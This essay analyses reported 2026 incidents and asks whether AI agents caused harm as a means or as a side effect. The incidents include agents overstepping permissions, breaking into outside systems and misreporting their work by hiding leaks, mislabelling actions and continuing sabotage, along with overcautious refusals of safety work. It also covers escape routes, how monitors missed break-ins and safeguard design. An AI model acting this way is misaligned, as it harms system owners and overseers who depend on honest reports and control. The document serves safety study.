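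| 26 June to 4 July | Agents gained administrator control of the server, and their heavy use eventually made it unavailable |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI took the compromised server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents found a new way to exchange messages and another flaw that let them reach the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents used exposed login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production dataset workers and download four private code repositories |

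Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and attributed them to an autonomous agent system, but could not say whose it was. OpenAI detected suspicious activity internally on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later.

OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests. The company certainly did not intend them, but the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and they apparently broke in to get them. The break-in was a means for the agents, while investigating and repairing it was at most a side effect, since that work did not benefit them.

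The failure of the package server on 4 July looks more like an accident, because the agents depended on the server to communicate. However, they might have foreseen that so much activity could overload it.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach accepts that the agents were probably looking for test solutions, but points out that their actions do not prove a general hostile goal. That seems right. The setting also limits what we can infer about released models. An internal research model was responsible for much of the activity, and the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI includes in customers' versions.

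The incident is still a useful test of Bratman's account. On 5 July OpenAI began to remove the agents' routes to the internet, but the agents still had their reasons for wanting access. They found other routes within about two days of the restart, as we would expect from agents that intended to get online. An observer might have guessed where they would go, because on 13 May an agent looking for a missing file had searched Hugging Face, thinking its task might have come from there.

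The activity from May to July came from many agents that worked on separate tasks and left messages for one another, not from one agent pursuing a plan. The agents that rebuilt the message system in July used a model that had trained while the earlier system was available. The behavior may have persisted because of the messages, that training, or similar tasks that gave each new agent the same reason to look for answers. Identifying one agent's intention and shutting that agent down would not have stopped the others.

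The incidents in which Anthropic's models also entered real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises are harder to classify. The models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Claude treated the systems it found as part of the exercise. If that was a sincere mistake, the harm to the systems' owners was an accident.

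In one case, Anthropic tested this explanation by changing the record of what Claude Mythos 5 had seen to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely, but still took offensive actions. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain why it was willing to take them. Anthropic notes that its models never departed from the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop. Like OpenAI's agents, they seem to have used the intrusions as a means to complete a task.

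### When an incidental harm gives an agent something to hide

Suppose Agent B learns, after erasing the backups, that the company will treat any data loss as a failed migration. B knowingly caused the loss as a side effect, but hiding it would now be a means of completing the task.

B would still differ from A. If a copy of the backups turned up, B could restore it and would have less to hide, while A would want to destroy it. Either agent might send the staff a misleading report, so an investigator who found only the report could not tell A from B.

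The clearest example of this sequence is the Mythos Preview incident with the forbidden answer. Anthropic reports that the model obtained the exact answer by accident. The model then tried to solve the problem independently instead of disclosing this and declining to continue, and it reasoned explicitly that its submission should not be too accurate. The accident had given it a new reason to deceive the user. Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal activity that it was aware of the deception during this and similar episodes.

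In another experiment, for its system card on Mythos 5, Anthropic gave its models problems to solve on the company's own systems, where weak access controls could expose the answers. It considered only runs in which a model had seen leaked information. When the instructions described using such information as cheating, every Claude model became less likely to mention using it in its final explanation.

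We would expect this if models hide a breach to avoid the consequences of admitting it. But the warning could also have led some models to ignore what they had seen, leaving them with less to explain. Anthropic did find models reasoning about how to ignore leaked data, and it considered the signs of deliberate concealment relatively harmless. In the vast majority of cases, the models admitted what they had seen when asked directly. Even when instructed to report leaks, however, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of runs.

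An agent that exceeds its authority does not always hide what it does. In another case, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files it needed, so it prepared a script that would grant the permission and then delete itself. The model labelled the script clearly and told the user about it in its final message, though an investigator who knew only that the script was missing might suspect a cover-up.

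Concealment can also be part of the plan from the start. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview had been told to take only actions that changed nothing, but needed information it could get only by posting a comment. It tried to post the comment while labelling the command a dry run. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, the model said it had been an accident. The false label was meant to get the comment posted, while the excuse was a response to getting caught.

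The UK AI Security Institute gave models records in which an AI had already started to sabotage safety research, then checked whether the models continued the sabotage. In results published by Anthropic, Mythos 5 actively continued it in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Mythos 5 did not sabotage anything when the record contained no earlier sabotage.

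The institute suggests that small misaligned actions could grow into larger ones in this way. But it had supplied the initial misconduct itself, so the models may have continued because they treated the earlier actions as an example to follow, rather than because they had something to hide. Gemini followed such an example when Liu and colleagues presented bad advice as its own previous answers.

Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions with earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and none with the final version. The few detailed cases still show a weakness in forecasts based on how an agent first caused harm. Once the agent learns that the harm could have bad consequences for it, its reasons for acting change, and the operator needs a new forecast.

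### How selective reporting limits the evidence

METR's 44 incidents are not a random sample. Eighteen came from its own capability tests. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions and chose these 18 because they seemed the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, and most of those incidents probably involved real use. Companies anonymously shared the remaining 2. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour.

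A sample like this can make concealment look much more common than it is. Suppose that agents knowingly exceed their authority 1,000 times and hide it in 50 of those cases, or 5%. If reviewers publish all 50 hidden cases but only 38 of the other 950 (1 in 25), 57% of the published cases will involve concealment, which is also the share of METR's incidents that involve both overreach and deception. The true rate may be very different from 5%, but we cannot work it out from the published share.

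Other gaps in the record could make concealment look rarer than it is. If an agent hid damage so well that neither its user nor the company's monitoring found it, the incident would not appear in any catalogue. Anthropic's rate of less than one in a million likewise includes only the cover-ups that its monitoring could recognise.

The catalogue is also weak evidence of which company's models are most dangerous. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and the other 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This may be because Anthropic published more detail. A company that published nothing would add no incidents to this count, no matter how its agents behaved.

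METR is open about how much it depended on the companies' cooperation. The companies could leave the assessment without public explanation until they approved the use of their private information. They could also redact that information, and METR explicitly noted only the redactions it thought mattered greatly to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

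The same uncertainty affects the companies' own reports. thezvi found Anthropic's August 2026 risk report moderately reassuring, but only on the assumption that the company had not silently left out the worst. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the same report a model more capable than Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot collect incidents involving a model they cannot use, so for the strongest systems they depend almost entirely on what the developer tells them.

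The published cases show that agents sometimes harm others as a means, and that an accident can lead an agent to deceive its user. They do not establish whether agents like A go on to do worse things more often than agents like B. To compare them, researchers would need records of ordinary, quickly repaired damage as well as the striking incidents that companies chose to publish.

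## Whether the classification changes the choice of safeguard

A company that has just lost its backups cannot wait for such records before deciding whether to keep using the agent, and on what terms. Finding out whether it has an Agent A or an Agent B will help only if the answer would change the company's choice of safeguard.

### What each safeguard assumes about the agent

| Safeguard | Against Agent B | Against Agent A |
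|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Prevent the loss, though B may look for space elsewhere | Prevent the loss if A cannot get around the limit |
| Backups and reversible actions | Work well, because B has no reason to touch the copies | Work only if A cannot reach the copies |
| Clearer instructions | Work if B follows them | Work if A's aim came from its instructions |
| Retraining | Works if the developer has found the cause | Works if the developer has found the cause |
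| Monitoring | Usually has to catch open damage | May have to catch hidden damage |
| Withdrawal | Works until a similar agent takes over | Works until a similar agent takes over |

Permission limits require the least knowledge of an agent's reasons, but an agent with few permissions can often do little useful work. Anthropic did not let Claude Mythos Preview manage access controls, but the model still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about. Anthropic therefore did not rely on limited permissions alone to rule any of them out.

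Extra copies protect the company well against B but would give A more targets. This is the clearest case in which a safeguard's effectiveness depends on the agent's intention. The company can remove that dependence by denying every agent access to the copies and the power to restore them.

When the safeguard is clearer instructions, the facts an agent responds to may matter more than whether the harm is a means or a side effect. In the exercises that led Anthropic's models to break into real outside systems, the prompts did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic later reran parts of these incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when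 they gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Both models used the break-ins as a means of solving the exercise, so an operator could not have learned from the classification which clarification each one needed.

Retraining depends heavily on finding the cause of the behaviour. Anthropic traced its models' blackmail mainly to gaps in their safety training, after also considering whether their training in being helpful, honest and harmless was faulty or whether they had generalised badly from other training. Each explanation suggests a different repair, and the company could not have chosen the right one just by knowing that the blackmail was a means to an end. The repair took several months to develop. Anthropic has deliberately left some other behaviour alone, such as whistleblowing by its models, because it has not studied the causes closely enough.

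Monitoring can help against both agents if staff see the damage in time to act. Anthropic considers after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions. A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can also repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

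A monitoring system that focuses on the most dangerous motives can overlook large incidental losses. In two incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Both triggered an initial alert, but a later filter did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter emphasised behaviour that could lead to catastrophe.

### A worked decision

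Suppose a company has to choose between limiting an agent's permissions and withdrawing it for retraining. The numbers below are illustrative costs in arbitrary units.

| Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard | Later losses if the harm was a side effect | Later losses if the agent sought the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| Withdrawal and retraining | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Here an agent *sought* the harm if it caused it as an end or a means. The losses of 60 assume that such an agent can often find a way around the permission limits. If *q* is the probability that the agent sought the harm, the expected totals are:

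- permission limits: 1 + 2(1 − *q*) + 60*q* = 3 + 58*q*
- withdrawal and retraining: 10 + 1(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 11 + 4*q*

At *q* = 0.1, the expected total is 8.8 for permission limits and 11.4 for withdrawal and retraining, so the company should limit the agent's permissions. The totals are equal when 54*q* = 8, which gives a *q* of about 0.15. Above that value, withdrawal and retraining is the better choice.

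If the company knew for certain whether the agent had sought the harm, it would limit permissions when the harm was a side effect, for a total of 3, and withdraw the agent when it had sought the harm, for a total of 15. At *q* = 0.1, the expected total would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2. Knowing this would save 4.6, so the company should pay no more than 4.6 for an investigation.

Knowledge is most valuable near the switching point, where it would save about 6.8. At *q* = 0.01 it would save only 0.46, because the company would almost always limit permissions anyway.

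Real tests of intention make mistakes. Suppose a test flags a share *s* of the agents that sought the harm and a share *f* of those that did not. If the company withdraws every agent it flags, the test saves 4.6*s* − 7.2*f* at *q* = 0.1. A test that flags 80% of the agents that sought the harm and 10% of the others saves about 3.0. One that flags 30% and 20% does slightly worse than no test, so the company should ignore it.

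Suppose the company can strengthen the permission limits, at no extra cost, so that losses are only 3 when the agent seeks the harm. Permission limits then cost 3 in total for a side effect and 4 for sought harm, compared with 11 and 15 for withdrawal. Because they are the better choice in both cases, the classification has no value for this decision. At *q* = 0.1, the stronger limits would reduce the expected total from 8.8 to 3.1, a saving of 5.7. This is more than perfect knowledge of the agent's intention would have saved under the weaker limits.

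The company could also limit permissions immediately and investigate while the agent keeps working. This would be sensible unless the agent could do most of the possible damage in its next job.

### Mistaking one agent for the other

In the example, treating sought harm as carelessness costs the company 46 more than the right response would (61 instead of 15), while treating carelessness as sought harm costs it only 8 more (11 instead of 3). The company should therefore withdraw the agent whenever *q* is above about 0.15, even if the harm was probably a side effect.

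Developers can make the serious mistake if they rely on tests that miss a hidden motive. A reassuring result is weak without evidence that the test would have caught the behaviour. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI safely when it may be misaligned, argues that current tests do not strongly support such conclusions.

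In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, but it later blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. The company was correcting its view of how innocent the mistakes were, not reclassifying a side effect as a means. But the correction still affected the choice of safeguard, because the earlier interpretation pointed mainly to the test environment, while the later one gave Anthropic a stronger reason to examine how it trained the models.

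Developers who mistake a side effect for a means may look for a motive that does not exist. Claude models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. A suspicious observer might have thought they were trying to obstruct it. Anthropic traced the refusals to certain stylistic features of the prompts and corrected an imbalance in its training data, without training the models on safety research.

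Treating B as hostile could also create new problems. If the company removed permissions that B needed for its work, B might look for ways around the restrictions, as Mythos Preview did. If the company took those attempts as further proof of hostility, it might tighten the restrictions and provoke more attempts.

Calling harm careless can affect how much attention it receives, though it does not make the harm unimportant. Anthropic is more likely to assign a team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. That is a reasonable use of limited staff time, as long as someone also adds up the small losses.

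### How far a motive extends

In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasons that a model can cause the harms it studies only if the model attempts a harmful action and the action succeeds. We can write this as

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Anthropic judges the two factors separately, in words, rather than calculating their product. It bases the first judgement on evidence about the model's behaviour and the second on evidence about monitoring and security.

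A would keep trying after a failure, so its intention affects the chance of success as well as the chance of an attempt. The word "attempt" also fits B poorly, because B is trying to empty a volume, not to destroy backups.

Anthropic also describes an extreme case in which a side effect might become dangerous. A model trying only to get around a permission limit might set up an unauthorised deployment outside the company's monitoring, which Anthropic considers possible but unlikely. Anthropic treats the model's probable unwillingness to start such a deployment as weak protection, and the model's probable unwillingness to use one for harm as somewhat stronger protection. Separating the two comes close to considering the deployment's purpose.

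Most of Anthropic's analysis of motive uses a different distinction. A model has *coherent misalignment* if it behaves like a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent, with misaligned processing influencing most of its actions. It has *context-dependent misalignment* if the misaligned behaviour appears only in certain situations. Anthropic treats these as ends of a scale and suggests measuring coherence roughly by the share of possible inputs that produce misaligned processing.

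Agents A and B could each be anywhere on this scale. A might try to stop people from correcting its work in nearly every job, or only when its instructions count any reversal as a failure. B might disregard other people's files in most of its jobs, or only when it is short of time. Coherence describes how widely a motive operates, which is a different question from whether one harm in a particular plan is a means or a side effect.

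Anthropic thinks coherent misalignment is more dangerous, partly because the model is more likely to act on the best opportunities for harm. A coherently misaligned model might also take many small actions that add up to a catastrophe, and training may have put pressure on it to look well behaved. But if misalignment is rare and independent between agents, other copies of the model can help check its work.

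Coherent misalignment is also easier to find. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 in 10 situations and another in 1 in 10,000. If researchers run 1,000 independent tests on each, in situations that resemble the models' real work, they will almost certainly catch the first model but have only about a 9.5% chance of catching the second. If the second model then does a million jobs, it will misbehave in about 100 of them. These figures are the same whether the model causes harm as a means or as a side effect.

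The difference affects which evidence a developer should rely on. Anthropic relies more on alignment tests to find coherent misalignment, and more on monitoring and internal trial use to find context-dependent misalignment. In one exercise, its researchers trained a model to introduce coding errors only after it had worked across several contexts with the same memory file. The alignment tests failed to identify the model, but monitoring detected the harmful behaviour.

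thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous. The context that triggers it might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a position from which it could gain a great deal. This is a good objection to using the share of inputs as a measure of danger. A model that misbehaves in very few situations could still do enormous harm if they are the most important ones.

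### The August calculation and the change of rating

In August 2026, Anthropic used a more elaborate structure. It divided misalignment into known and unknown forms, and separated *pervasive* misalignment, which appears over a broad range of inputs, from the context-dependent kind. As thezvi summarises the method, the risk from each form is a product:

risk = P(the misalignment exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

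The table lists Anthropic's main claims about each form. "Severe" means the misalignment could contribute to one of the catastrophic pathways in the report.

| Form of misalignment | Danger before safeguards | Chance that safeguards prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

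This structure doesn't separate harms that were means from harms that were side effects, but that difference could change any of the three factors. An agent that sought the harm might work to defeat a safeguard, which would raise the share of harm that gets through. thezvi also worries that Anthropic is too reassured by the fact that its models' known misbehaviour served their assigned tasks.

The rating for this kind of risk had been stable for most of a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from the models in use that summer as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave nearly the same rating in February 2026. In April it again rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In June it corrected a summary in the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document, and in late July it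 still described the related model Claude Fable 5 as posing very low risk.

Less than a month later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August report. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain.

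The change did not depend on discovering a new motive. The break-ins changed Anthropic's view of how severe the consequences of familiar failures could be, though it later found no new kind of misalignment in them.

The size of the change is hard to judge because, as far as thezvi can tell, Anthropic has not strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". thezvi would lean towards "medium". Outside checking has also been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

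### What developers changed after reckless incidents

After the early Mythos Preview incidents, Anthropic added training tasks that tempted the model to gain extra permissions, delete things while cleaning up, use destructive workarounds or go beyond its assignment, and penalised it when it did. These categories describe the model's behaviour and cover both A's and B's erasures, whatever their purpose.

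Some of the tasks began after the misbehaviour had happened. They trained the model to admit it and avoid making it worse, which could help when an agent has a reason to hide an accident. Anthropic rewarded the model only for avoiding the misbehaviour, not for finishing the task, because a reward for finishing might have encouraged it to misbehave less visibly.

All the severe incidents Anthropic observed involved model versions that predated some of its most effective training changes. That suggests the changes helped, but Anthropic did not isolate the effect of these tasks. It also thinks that errors in how other training tasks were built may have contributed to the incidents.

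After the break-ins it reported in July, Anthropic first changed the models' surroundings. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It moved its high-risk tests to better-isolated systems and built a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI made similar changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its new tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity and pause the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026).

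Anthropic also asked its testing partners to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. If a connection turns out to exist, the instruction still applies, but the claim that there is no access is false and may lead the model to think the connection is simulated. Partners should also check that each exercise has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when they cannot complete a task as intended.

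These changes address access, misunderstanding and obstacles, which can lead to harm either as a means or as a side effect. None of the changes requires anyone to decide which kind a particular harm was.

Other changes depended on Anthropic's suspicion that the models were willing to do harm partly because some training tasks reward cheating or can't be solved without it. Anthropic had begun to address this before the July disclosures. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after signs of reward hacking, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking or being broken, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

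To test the theory, researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked internal and outside systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several publicly available models. This is good evidence that such training can lead a model to do harm to complete a task, but it is not good evidence that the training caused the July incidents. Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 break-in.

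Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks updated training may explain the improvement but is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. An operator would still need to keep a model with a 30% rate away from systems it could damage.
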